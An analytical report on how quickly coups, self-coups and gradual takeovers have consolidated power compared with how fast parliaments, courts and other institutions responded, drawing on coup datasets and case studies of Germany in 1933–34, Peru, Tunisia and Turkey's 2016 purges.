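# How fast power has been seized and how fast institutions have responded

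## What is being timed: coups, self-coups and gradual takeovers

A seizure of power occurs when a person or group takes control of a government illegally, or when someone who already governs breaks free of the limits on the office. Some seizures collapse within hours, while others continue for years through laws and appointments that can each look minor. Parliaments, courts, security forces, foreign governments and voters have all stopped seizures, but each needs time to act. The practical question for a particular country is whether any institution would act before it was too late once a leader had started to remove the limits on the office.

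The same question matters in the debate on AI. Some people expect institutions to adapt to leaders who use AI systems to grab power, and others doubt that institutions would have time. Both sides need to know how fast people have seized power, and how fast institutions have responded, without AI.

### Three kinds of seizure

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. "Illegal" excludes lawful pressure, such as a Thai general's advice to the prime minister in 2008 to step down amid mass protests. "Overt" excludes plots and rumors, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. Requiring the perpetrators to belong to the state excludes rebels and invading armies. The standard example is Chile in 1973, where the army under General Augusto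 Pinochet ousted Salvador Allende's government. Soldiers lead most coups, according to *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), but civilians lead a small number. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because too little of the army would support it.

In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a sitting leader acts illegally against other institutions to keep or extend power. *What is a self-coup?* (Chin and Wright, The Conversation, December 2024) describes it as a coup in reverse. Its examples include Tunisia, where President Kais Saied moved against parliament and the judiciary in July 2021 and was still in power more than three years later, and South Korea, where the president's attempt in December 2024 lasted only hours. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, includes speed in the concept, describing self-coups as rapid moves by leaders to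 "overthrow" their own governments.

Chin and Wright report that more than half of self-coup attempts in democracies target the legislature or the judiciary, so the leader often starts by attacking a body that would otherwise have to respond. Around 40% aim to undermine an election or to keep its winner from taking office, and in about one in five the leader suspends or annuls the constitution. Only a quarter involve an emergency declaration, so a rule that makes emergency powers expire would not directly constrain most of these attempts.

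An incumbent takeover is any expansion of power by a sitting leader that weakens the limits on the office, whether sudden or gradual. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, apply the term to both democracies and autocracies, citing Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary and Xi Jinping's in China. They use one category for both because a long takeover can move a country from one type of regime to the other, as happened in Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. The category includes self-coups. Goldsmith instead reserves "incumbent takeover" for incremental, quasi-legal steps and treats self-coups as a class that overlaps with it.

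The hardest cases to classify are those in which every step has legal approval. In 2017, President Evo Morales of Bolivia got around the presidential term limit with the courts' approval. Chin and Wright exclude the case from their data because the procedure was constitutional, although they accept that such a change can damage democracy. But Baturo and Tolstrup list avoiding term limits among the typical forms of a takeover. Anyone who watches only for illegal acts will miss this route, and so will any institution that can intervene only when the law is broken.

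### Seizure time and response time

Whether an institution acted in time depends on two durations, both measured from the first open act that is illegal or that removes power from another institution. Seizure time (*S*) ends at consolidation, the stage after which no domestic institution can in practice reverse the seizure. Response time (*R*) ends at an institution's decision that takes effect. Statements of protest and rulings that everyone ignores do not count. An institution can stop the seizure only if *R* < *S*.

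Both numbers are rarely known for the same event. In August 1991, Soviet officials deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. The resistance to them therefore succeeded within about three days, but nobody can observe how long the officials would have needed to make their rule irreversible. A failed seizure gives only a lower bound for *S*, which is the time it took to stop the seizure. A successful one gives at least a rough date for consolidation, but the response time is missing because the institution acted too late or never acted.

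A leader can also consolidate power long after the old government has gone. Allende's government fell in 1973, but *Personalism and Executive Takeovers*, by Baturo and Tolstrup, dates the personalist character of the Chilean regime from 1978. By that dating, Pinochet took another five years to overcome anyone inside the military regime who might have restrained him. Any figure for how long a seizure took should therefore state which limits on power had disappeared by the end. The start of a gradual takeover is also uncertain, because the first step may look harmless when it happens.

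### How many seizures, and how many succeed

Several groups of researchers have listed these events, with totals ranging from 46 to 1,161. The largest list is from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois. The totals differ mostly because the groups chose to count different things.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | Overt coup attempts, without plots or self-coups | 457 |
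| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | Coups, failed attempts and conspiracies, with self-coups | 1,161 |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Self-coups | 147 |
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders, including failures | 46 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | Incumbent takeovers in democracies and autocracies | 495 |

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets into a list of 2,141 candidate events. They discarded events they could not verify and events that were something other than coups, such as insurgencies, protests or plots. They also discarded 52 cases in which the chief executive had seized extra power. Of the 457 remaining coup attempts, 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

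The Cline Center's total divides into 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Realized coups make up 41% of all events, but 54% if conspiracies are excluded. Treating the first figure as a success rate would make coups seem much easier to stop than they are. The Cline Center added 161 events in two updates, in January 2025 and February 2026, but 113 of them came from re-examining other researchers' data, including events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The growth of the list therefore does not mean that coups have become more frequent.

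Researchers disagree about whether even some well-documented cases were coups. In March 2009 Madagascar's president resigned after an army mutiny, and in June the Honduran military removed President Manuel Zelaya. Powell and Thyne count both as coups. But Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, list both as forced changes of leadership that were not coups, and they stress that the Honduran Congress followed constitutional procedure in choosing Zelaya's successor.

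The definition of a self-coup is even less settled. Besides the 147 events, Goldsmith found 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria. Counting them would raise the total by about 60%. Chin and Wright list fewer cases, 46, mainly because they cover only democratically elected leaders. Baturo and Tolstrup count 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries, or nearly 1.8 per leader. Some leaders evidently still had limits on their power to remove after their first takeover, so an institution that fails to respond to the first may get another chance.

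More than four in five of the self-coups in Chin and Wright's data succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. This comparison needs care, partly because their article describes a dataset that was then still forthcoming, an extension to self-coups of the coup data introduced in *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021). With 46 cases, a success rate above 80% means at most nine failures, so a few disputed codings would shift it noticeably. The two rates also cover different populations, since the self-coups are those of elected leaders, while the ordinary coups took place under governments of every kind. Finally, a president who expects the army to refuse will usually not try, and researchers will find little evidence of an attempt abandoned before any public act.

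It would take a lot of error to close the gap, though. For the rate to fall to one half, at least 14 of the recorded successes would have to be failures, or some 28 failed attempts would have to be missing from the data. A leader already in office therefore seems harder to stop than a group of officers trying to get in, even if the exact margin is uncertain. This is to be expected, because the incumbent starts with the chain of command, the treasury and a claim to be obeyed.

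The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses data from 1945 to 2024, found that leaders who came to power through coups had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than leaders who extended their own rule. But a failed self-coup usually ends a leader's career. Chin and Wright know of only one leader who held office for more than a year after failing.

The higher success rate is more relevant to an elected government today, because self-coups have replaced coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s. Coups had been the leading cause during the Cold War. A third of the self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 took place in the decade before Chin and Wright wrote. To explain the rise, they suggest that democracies have become less willing to punish coup leaders and that politics has become more personal, but they say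 it needs more research.

### The seven-day rule

A success rate depends on how long a seizure must last before it counts as a success. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They took this threshold from earlier work, going back to a 1973 study by William Thompson, and call it "somewhat arbitrary". The Soviet case shows why they wanted a minimum period. The plotters deposed Gorbachev and were in charge for three days, which might otherwise have counted as a successful coup.

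Powell and Thyne considered an alternative from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, who counted a coup as successful if it installed a government of the conspirators' own choosing. They thought this test was better in theory but unworkable in practice, because it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 later held elections in which members of the military could not run. It is hard to say whether they succeeded by O'Kane's test, but easy if success is measured by how long they held power.

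Marshall and Marshall instead require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least one month. A coup that collapsed in its third week would therefore be a success in one dataset and a failure in the other, even if no one disputed the facts. Requiring a minimum duration also means that a new event can't be given a final coding right away. After an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, Powell posted a tentative entry and promised to update it with the outcome within a week.

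Seven days is the minimum time plotters must hold power for a coup to count as successful, and it doesn't measure how long the seizure took. Some successful coups were reversed much later. In Sierra Leone, Major Johnny Paul Koroma overthrew President Ahmad Kabbah in May 1997 and held power long enough to pass both the seven-day and the one-month test. Nigerian-led troops drove him out in February 1998, and Kabbah returned to office on March 10. Failed attempts all receive the same code, whether loyal troops crushed them in an hour or they collapsed on the sixth day.

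The one-week threshold does not work for self-coups. A president is already in office on the first day, so staying another week is no evidence that the attempt worked. Success depends on whether the closed parliament stays closed or the annulled election stays annulled, and Chin and Wright's article sets no number of days for that. For gradual takeovers, Baturo and Tolstrup estimate only the year in which each one began, which is too coarse to distinguish a response of three days from one of three months.

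Powell and Thyne's 49.7% reflects only the fastest institutional checks. Soldiers who refuse orders on the first night can make a coup count as a failure under the seven-day rule, but a court ruling a month later or an election a year later can't, even if it completely undoes what the coup-makers did.

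## Dating a seizure: when it starts and when it can no longer be reversed

Historians can date most of the steps in a seizure to the day. It is harder to decide which step began it and which made it irreversible. For Hitler's takeover of Germany, reasonable choices of start and end points give a duration of anywhere from 24 days to 18 months. In Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021 the start is clearer, since each president shut down parliament on a single evening. It is still hard to say when the last institution lost the power to reverse the move.

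### Germany, 1933–34

President Paul von Hindenburg lawfully appointed Adolf Hitler, the leader of the Nazi Party, as chancellor on January 30, 1933. Hitler governed in coalition with the German National People's Party, and Nazis held only a minority of the cabinet posts. If the appointment is day 0, the main steps were:

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 30, 1933 | 0 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor |
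| February 4 | 5 | The cabinet restricts the press and lets police ban political meetings |
| February 6 | 7 | A decree strips Prussia's deposed government of its remaining powers |
| February 28 | 29 | The Reichstag fire decree suspends basic rights |
| March 5 | 34 | The Nazis win 43.9% of the vote in a national election |
| March 23 | 52 | Parliament passes the Enabling Act, in force the next day |
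| July 14 | 165 | The government bans all other parties |
| August 2, 1934 | 549 | Hindenburg dies and Hitler takes over the presidency |

Hitler's first open move against another institution was the decree of February 6, which is much less famous than the fire decree. In 1932 Franz von Papen, then chancellor, had deposed the government of Prussia, the largest German state, but a court had left the deposed ministers in control of Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. Schneider (1953) recounts in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* that Hitler met their representatives there on February 2 and demanded a change. Four days later Hindenburg's decree transferred the votes to Papen, who was now in Hitler's cabinet. The ministers sued the next day. The court still had not ruled when they resigned 48 days later, on March 27, and they then dropped the case.

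On February 27 a Dutch militant set fire to the parliament building, and the government falsely blamed a Communist plot. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that let the police jail opponents without a specific charge, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree*. The decree also let the central government take over any state that failed to keep order. In early March the government used this power to put commissioners in charge of Bavaria, Saxony, Hamburg and several other states. Within weeks the Nazis controlled every state government and therefore every vote in the Reichsrat.

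Police had arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats during the campaign, but after the March 5 election the Nazis still lacked a majority of their own in the Reichstag, the elected parliament. They needed their coalition partner to govern, as German History in Documents and Images' *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People* points out.

### What the Enabling Act transferred

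The Enabling Act let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including the budget and laws that departed from the constitution. Treaties no longer needed parliament's approval. The chancellor issued the cabinet's laws instead of the president, so Hindenburg could not block one by refusing to sign it. The full text, in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, also sets limits. The cabinet could not change the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat or the rights of the president, and its powers would lapse in April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced it.

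German parliaments had delegated lawmaking power before Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), by the German parliament's research service, lists 11 earlier enabling laws, on matters such as the First World War and the inflation of 1923. Hitler's cabinet began from the same model. On March 15, 1933, the interior minister proposed a power to take necessary "measures", in almost the same words as a 1923 law. Five days later, the draft let the cabinet make full laws, including ones that overrode the constitution.

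### How the government got two-thirds

Amending the constitution required two-thirds of the 647 deputies, or 432, to be present, and two-thirds of those present to vote in favor. The coalition had only 340 seats, so its opponents could try to block the bill by staying away. The 81 Communists were already in custody or in hiding. If the 120 Social Democrats and the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party had also stayed away, only 427 deputies would have remained, five short of the quorum.

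The government closed this route on the day of the vote by changing the Reichstag's rules. Deputies who were absent without an excuse now counted as present, and Hermann Göring, a Nazi leader and the Reichstag's president, decided which excuses were valid. Only the Social Democrats objected. Schneider considers the change a clear breach of the constitution and argues that the Reichstag gave up parliamentary democracy when it accepted the change, before it had debated the Enabling Act.

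Hitler also negotiated with the Catholic Centre Party, which had 73 seats. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from that party, later said that Hitler had promised a letter about restoring the civil liberties suspended in February, and that it never arrived. Schneider doubts Brüning's timing but accepts that there were negotiations, because the party's leader referred to them in the chamber. The Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats out and stationed their paramilitaries inside. The bill's second reading took about three minutes and the third about one. It passed by 444 votes to 94.

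The attendance figures don't support the research service's view that the two-thirds majority was due to the change in the rules. There were 538 deputies present, and Schneider concludes that the new rule played no part in the count. The rule may still have affected the result, because it made a boycott pointless.

The exclusions did not produce the two-thirds majority by themselves either. If all 107 excluded deputies had attended and voted No, the bill would still have had 444 of 645 votes, or 69%. But in a full chamber it needed the Centre Party's 72 Yes votes, without which it would have had only 58%. The exclusions in effect took away the party's veto, because with the 107 deputies shut out, the bill would have passed by 372 to 166 even if the Centre Party had voted No. Hitler wanted the party's support anyway, and told the cabinet that it would raise the government's prestige abroad.

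The Reichsrat let the bill through unanimously and without debate the same evening, and Hindenburg signed it the next day. According to Schneider, no other law went through the Weimar Republic's amendment procedure so quickly.

The limits written into the act did not last long. Laws of March 31 and April 7 ended the independence of the state governments, which left the Reichsrat with nothing to represent, and the government abolished it in February 1934. When the leader of the German National People's Party left the cabinet in June 1933, lawyers could have argued that the government had changed and the act had lapsed, but the prevailing view was that the government remained the same as long as Hitler was chancellor. In July the government cancelled the Social Democrats' seats and banned every party but its own, so the Reichstag was left with only Hitler's followers. The last limit, the rights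 of the president, disappeared when Hindenburg died.

### Peru, 1992–93, and Tunisia, 2021–22

Alberto Fujimori and Kais Saied, both elected presidents, began by shutting down parliament, but they took the later steps in a different order and at very different speeds.

| Step | Peru | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|
| President shuts down parliament | April 5, 1992 (day 0) | July 25, 2021 (day 0) |
| Decree lets the president make laws | April 7 (day 2) | September 22 (day 59) |
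| Formal dissolution of parliament | April 7 (day 2) | March 30, 2022 (day 248) |
| President removes top judges or the judges' council | April 9 (day 4) | February 2022 (about day 200) |
| Referendum on a new constitution | October 31, 1993 (day 574) | July 25, 2022 (day 365) |

In Peru, troops occupied the legislature and the Palace of Justice on the first night. The UN Commission on Human Rights (1999) dates the decree that suspended the constitution to two days later. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992* found that dissolving the Senate was unconstitutional under any circumstances, but Peru's courts soon lost the ability to rule that way. On April 9 Fujimori removed 13 Supreme Court justices and all eight members of the constitutional tribunal. On April 23 (day 18) he removed another 130 judges and prosecutors, by a decree that barred judges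 from challenging their dismissal in court.

Members of Congress invoked their constitutional power to remove the president and swore in the first vice president, Máximo San Román, in his place. The armed forces ignored San Román, so this does not count as an effective response, even though it was legally correct.

On May 18 (day 43), under pressure from the Organization of American States, Fujimori promised to hold an election for a congress that would rewrite the constitution. Peruvians voted on November 22 (day 231), nine days after a group of officers had tried and failed to overthrow him. The two largest parties boycotted the election, and Fujimori's supporters won 44 of the 80 seats. The US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1992* still treated the outcome as open, saying that a return to democratic institutions would depend on how independent the new Congress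 and the courts turned out to be.

In April 1993 the new Congress was investigating the abduction of nine students and a professor, in which the army was implicated. On April 20 (day 380) the army commander threatened Congress and sent tanks into the streets, and the pro-government majority closed the inquiry. This is good evidence that Congress could not restrain the army. Its bearing on Fujimori's own power is less clear, since the threat came from a general.

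Voters narrowly approved the new constitution in October 1993, and it took effect on December 31 (day 635). The *U.S. Department of State Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1993* (1994) describes this as formally ending the constitutional crisis. One could equally say it completed the seizure, because the new constitution gave the executive more power than the old one had. The report also predicted that the constitution would make the courts more independent, although hundreds of provisional judges and prosecutors Fujimori had appointed in 1992 were still in their posts.

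In Tunisia, Saied took 59 days to gain the powers that Fujimori had taken in two. On July 25, 2021, he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament for 30 days. As the 30 days ran out, he extended the suspension until further notice. Tunisia had never set up the constitutional court that could have reviewed either decision. In September, Presidential Decree 117 set aside most of the 2014 constitution and gave him the power to legislate by decree.

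Parliament still formally existed, and on March 30, 2022 many of its members met online and voted to cancel Saied's emergency measures. He dissolved parliament that day. Exactly one year after Saied suspended parliament, a referendum approved a constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency.

### Choosing the start

A seizure could start with the leader's appointment, the first decree or the first use of force. The appointment is the easiest to date, and most accounts of Germany use it. Ryback (2026) writes in *53 Days* that Hitler overturned a democracy in less than eight weeks. The Enabling Act took effect on March 24, 53 days after Hitler's appointment on January 30. The vote on March 23 came 52 days after the appointment, or on day 53 if January 30 counts as day 1, which is why different accounts give 52 and 53 days for the vote.

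Seizure time and response time should both be measured from the leader's first open act in seizing power, not from his appointment. Hitler's appointment on January 30 was legal, so a court had nothing to strike down. Fujimori and Saied had been in office for almost two years before they moved against parliament, and those years should not count as part of the seizure. In Germany the first open act was the Prussian decree of February 6. The act has to be the leader's own because Papen had deposed the Prussian government six months before Hitler took office, and counting from then would start Hitler's seizure under another chancellor.

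If a seizure is dated by the use of force, the obvious date in Germany is February 28, when the Reichstag Fire Decree allowed mass arrests. Using force as the test doesn't change the dates for Peru and Tunisia, because their presidents used soldiers from the start.

The date of an act can also differ from the date of the paperwork. Fujimori's troops closed Congress two days before the decree, while Saied's parliament had been shut for eight months before he dissolved it. The date is harder to fix for the Communists' seats in Germany. The research service says the Nazis annulled them three days after the March 5 election, but Schneider finds no legal basis for this until a law of March 31, eight days after the vote on the Enabling Act. An assessor should use the date on which an institution could no longer function and note the legal date separately, because otherwise a leader who delays the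 paperwork will appear to have moved slowly.

### Choosing the end

The end date makes a much bigger difference. Each cell below gives the length of the German seizure in days.

| Start | Enabling Act in force, March 24, 1933 | Other parties banned, July 14, 1933 | Presidency and army, August 2, 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment, January 30 | 53 | 165 | 549 |
| Prussian decree, February 6 | 46 | 158 | 542 |
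| Fire decree, February 28 | 24 | 136 | 520 |

Changing the start moves the answer by at most 29 days. Changing the end moves it by 496.

March 24 is the natural end date if legal authority is the test. By then Hitler's cabinet could make almost any law, and judges accepted that it was entitled to. Arnold Brecht, who had represented the deposed Prussian government, thought that judges and officials would probably have defended the republic against an open coup, but that they saw no choice except to obey a lawfully appointed chancellor with an act of parliament behind him. Schneider agrees. If so, the vote gave Hitler the obedience of judges and officials, which he could not easily have gained by force.

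The jurist Christian Bickenbach, whom the research service quotes, thinks the takeover probably could not have been stopped even if more deputies had voted No. On that view, the seizure was effectively complete before March 23. Neither claim can be tested, but Brecht at least identifies the obedience of people who were not Nazis as what Hitler would have lost in a defeat.

Hitler gained control of the police and the army at different times. The commissioners took over the police in the remaining states in early March 1933, but the army still answered to the president. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had the leaders of the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force that hoped to replace the army, murdered. The generals promised their support in return, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law on the Head of State of the German Reich*. When President Hindenburg died on August 2, a law that the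 cabinet had issued the day before merged the presidency with the chancellorship, and soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Hitler personally that same day. *The Reichswehr Swears an Oath of Allegiance to Adolf Hitler*, from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces the oath.

Dating the seizure by the removal of rivals gives July 14, 1933 if only the other parties count as rivals, and August 1934 if Hindenburg also counts. Until then Hindenburg, as president, could in principle have dismissed Hitler with the army's support. But he had signed the Prussian decree, the fire decree and the Enabling Act, and his health was failing by the spring of 1934. Whether he was still a check depends on whether an institution counts as one when it could act but shows no sign of doing so.

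Giving each institution its own deadline is more useful to an assessor than choosing one date for the whole country. The Reichsrat had lost its independence by the middle of March 1933. The Reichstag's last chance was March 23, 45 days after the Prussian decree. The president and the army had until August 2, 1934, so the figure of 18 months is correct for the army but badly misleading for parliament.

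An institution that tries to stop a seizure of power and fails has missed its deadline, perhaps by a long time. The Tunisian deputies' vote shows that parliament could no longer reverse Saied's measures on day 248, but we can't tell from it whether the same vote would have worked on day 30.

### Dating without hindsight

Knowing how a seizure ended makes it easy to date its consolidation too early. The Reichstag fire decree looks decisive today partly because the Nazis never repealed it. On the night Hindenburg signed it, UPI's *Germany gets martial law, constitutional safeguards suspended* (1933) reported that the restrictions would last until Communism was no longer a menace. A reader could have thought them temporary, and an election was still five days away.

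A deputy voting on the Enabling Act in March 1933 could look back on 11 earlier enabling laws, none of which had ended the republic. Theodor Heuss had published a book in 1932 warning of the danger Hitler posed, yet he and the other four deputies of his party voted for the act. They hoped it would tie Hitler to the existing legal system, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days*, a review of Ryback's book. However, Schneider says that those involved were well aware of the act's historical importance, and the Social Democrats opposed it openly and at great personal risk.

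Evidence from the time can also support a late date. UPI (1934) reported on August 2, 1934, that Hitler had become sole dictator that day. Less than three weeks later, a new oath for civil servants replaced loyalty to the constitution with loyalty to Hitler. The oath now looks like one more step in the consolidation of his power, but the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Oaths of Loyalty for All State Officials* cautions that many Germans would have understood it differently at the time.

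Hindsight also distorts the comparison between seizures and responses. If South Korea's president had succeeded in December 2024, historians might well have dated the end of Korean democracy to the night he acted. Because he failed, they instead record when his attempt failed. If researchers give every successful seizure the earliest plausible end date, seizures will look faster than they were, and institutions that had weeks to act will seem to have had no chance.

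An assessor can reduce this bias by recording, at each step, which institutions could still act, judging by the evidence available that day. In Tunisia on July 26, 2021, the list would have included the courts, the judges' council and a parliament due back in 30 days. By the following April, Saied had dissolved both parliament and the judges' council.

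## Mass arrests and dismissals from lists drawn up in advance

Preparation can also make a seizure of power look faster than it was. A government can arrest or dismiss thousands of people within days if officials have already chosen the names. Choosing them may take years, and outsiders see little of that work, so timing the seizure from the first arrest measures only its final stage.

The main example is Turkey, where part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016 that failed overnight. Within five months the government had dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, most of them by printing their names in lists attached to decrees. The purge fits the broad definition of an incumbent takeover because it removed thousands of judges who could have restrained the government.

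### From the coup to the dismissals

The coup began at about 10 p.m. on July 15. Officers bombed parliament, blocked bridges and seized a television station. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on the news by video call and urged supporters to go out into the streets. Civilians and loyal troops resisted, and by morning the coup was over. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) gives a toll of 246 dead and 2,194 wounded. By the army's count, 8,651 soldiers took part, about 1.5% of its personnel.

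The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States whose movement ran schools, charities and businesses in Turkey. Gülen denied any role. The Independent reported that by Sunday, July 17, the authorities had rounded up nearly 3,000 suspected military plotters and about as many judges and prosecutors. Loyal troops could catch soldiers at roadblocks without a list, but someone had to name the judges and prosecutors, because so many could not have been caught in the act.

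| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 15, 2016 | 0 | Officers attempt a coup |
| July 17 | 2 | The authorities have rounded up nearly 3,000 judges and prosecutors |
| July 20 | 5 | The government declares a state of emergency |
| July 25 | 10 | A decree dismisses soldiers by name |
| August 17 | 33 | A decree dismisses civil servants by name |
| December 10 | 148 | Dismissals have passed 100,000 |

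Most of these dates come from the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016). The commission gives advice on constitutional law to the Council of Europe, an organization of European states that includes Turkey. It accepted that Turkey had faced a dangerous armed conspiracy and had good reason to declare an emergency. But it found that the government had in effect legislated alone for more than two months, without any control by parliament or the Constitutional Court.

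The first emergency decree also barred courts from suspending any measure taken under it during the two-year emergency. A dismissed official therefore could not get an interim order, normally the quickest help a court can give.

### Whether the lists existed before the coup

On July 18 Johannes Hahn, the EU commissioner handling Turkey's membership bid, said it looked "as if something has been prepared". By then the authorities had issued detention orders for 2,745 judges and prosecutors, according to Turkish Minute's *EU’s Hahn says Turkish government had list of arrests before coup attempt*. Hahn inferred this preparation from the speed of the arrests and produced no document. Turkey's foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, rejected the claim and said Hahn was far from understanding events in the country, according to an Anadolu Agency report carried by Alaturka.

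Turkish officials later gave the Venice Commission an account that would explain the speed without a secret plan. They said Gülen's followers had tried to bring down the government in December 2013 by accusing some of its members of corruption. Officials then opened disciplinary investigations into many civil servants, officers and judges, or transferred them to other posts. Prosecutors indicted hundreds of alleged Gülenists before the coup, and courts convicted some of them. On this account, the state had been collecting names for more than two and a half years by July 2016.

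Other evidence comes from the navy, which built a scoring system called the FETÖ-Meter to find officers linked to Gülen. (FETÖ is the government's name for his movement.) The unit that ran the system started work on September 11, 2016, seven weeks after the first list of dismissed soldiers, so it cannot have produced that list. But the system's designer, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, said in an interview that he had begun designing such a system seven or eight years before the coup, and that the state authorities knew about it.

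Turkut and Yıldız interviewed a former officer who had spent three months in the unit copying lists into a database. He said the lists gave thousands of officers' pre-2016 ranks and included people who had died. He is one of only ten interviewees, all of whom had lost their jobs and sought refuge in Europe. Yaycı, the system's creator, may have exaggerated his own foresight, but he and one of its critics agree that the work started before the coup.

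Turkut and Yıldız also point out that almost half of their interviewees were outside Turkey on the night of the coup. This is weaker evidence that the lists were drawn up in advance, because the government dismissed people for links to Gülen and did not need to show that they had joined the coup.

The state therefore probably had many of the names beforehand. It is still disputed whether they were leads from ordinary investigations or a list of people to remove when an opportunity came. Neither would show that the government knew the coup was coming.

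### How officials chose the names

The government never officially published its criteria. Turkish officials told the Venice Commission that they combined many signs, including payments to Bank Asya, membership of certain trade unions and use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. They also considered subscriptions to Gülenist periodicals, reports from neighbors and colleagues, and whether someone had sent a child to a Gülenist school.

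All of these had been legal, and the Turkish authorities did not deny that state bodies had worked with the movement for years. The Venice Commission thought the government went too far in presuming that everyone who had dealt with the movement knew of its secret aims. It also found no final court judgment that had examined the movement as a whole and declared it a criminal or terrorist organization.

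The decisions on judges were just as general. In August 2016 the council that oversees Turkey's judges and prosecutors dismissed several thousand of them in one decision. The 60-page decision described the Gülen movement at length but cited no specific evidence against anyone on the attached list. The Constitutional Court dismissed two of its own members that month, and held that the law required only that a majority of the court be convinced they were linked to the movement.

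The FETÖ-Meter is better documented because a pro-government journalist published its score card in 2018 and Yaycı confirmed it was real. The tool was an Excel spreadsheet that added up points, far simpler than a modern AI system. A score of 3 or more meant dismissal, and a score from 2 to 3 meant suspension or dismissal. Officers who scored between 1 and 2 faced a thorough investigation, and the rest faced monitoring.

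| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organization that the emergency decrees closed | 3.0 |
| Conduct during the coup, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.8–3.0 |
| Belonging to a union or association that the decrees closed | 2.0 |
| Having a relative whom a decree had dismissed | 0.05–2.5 |
| Having a relative who had used or downloaded ByLock | 0.5–2.0 |
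| High marks from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |

An officer who had downloaded a messaging app could therefore score higher than one who had taken part in the coup. Because the score included points for relatives, one dismissal could cause another in the same family. The decrees closed organizations only after the coup, so officers lost their jobs for donations that had been lawful when they made them.

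The navy's unit collected data on at least 810,000 people, including 19 million lines of banking records, from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies. Yaycı said a written request was enough to get it. Turkut and Yıldız found no law authorizing any of this, only an order from the navy's commander. Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018) instead describes the database as a success that helped the army find infiltrators. But judging its accuracy requires knowing how many of the officers it flagged were guilty, not just how many it flagged, and the system was in use before any court had tested most of the cases.

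### How long a review took

The Venice Commission thought Turkey could have immediately suspended a very limited number of soldiers and police officers and then given them a fair hearing. It concluded that nobody could have properly considered tens of thousands of cases within a few weeks. Since courts could not cope with so many appeals, it supported a proposal for a special body to examine the cases individually.

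A few people got their jobs back sooner. By mid-November 2016 the judicial council had reinstated 198 judges. It had dismissed, or approved the dismissal of, most of the 3,673 who had lost their posts. The government said that thousands of civil servants had returned to work after objecting. But these officials depended for their reinstatement on the goodwill of the authorities that had removed them.

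The government told the Venice Commission that people named in the decrees could not challenge their dismissal in any Turkish court. Yet in November 2016 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a dismissed teacher's application because he had not tried the Turkish courts first.

The Turkish Council of Ministers' *Decree-Law on Establishment of the Inquiry Commission* (2017) created a review body on January 2, 2017. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that its members took office on May 22 and issued their first decisions on December 22, 2017. Those decisions came 515 days after the first list of dismissed soldiers.

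Meanwhile, the new inquiry commission kept other cases from going forward. The Constitutional Court of Turkey rejected 72,134 applications in 2017 because the applicants had not exhausted other remedies, which now included the commission. The European Court of Human Rights took the same approach that year. A Turkish human rights group cited by Turkish Minute warned in 2017 that the commission and the court appeals after it could take close to a decade.

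By July 3, 2020, the inquiry commission had accepted about 12,200 applications and rejected 96,000, with 18,100 still pending, according to Daily Sabah. It had accepted only about 11% of the cases it had decided. Its seven members had issued an average of about 117 decisions a day since December 2017, counting weekends. They had a large staff, but at that pace the members can hardly have examined each case closely themselves.

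The comparison between how long the dismissals took and how long their review took depends heavily on the starting point.

| Start of the dismissal process | Days to the first list | Days from the list to the first review decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup, July 15, 2016 | 10 | 515 | 1 to 52 |
| National Security Council names "parallel structures" as a threat, October 30, 2014 | 634 | 515 | 1 to 0.8 |
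| Corruption allegations, December 17, 2013 | 951 | 515 | 1 to 0.5 |

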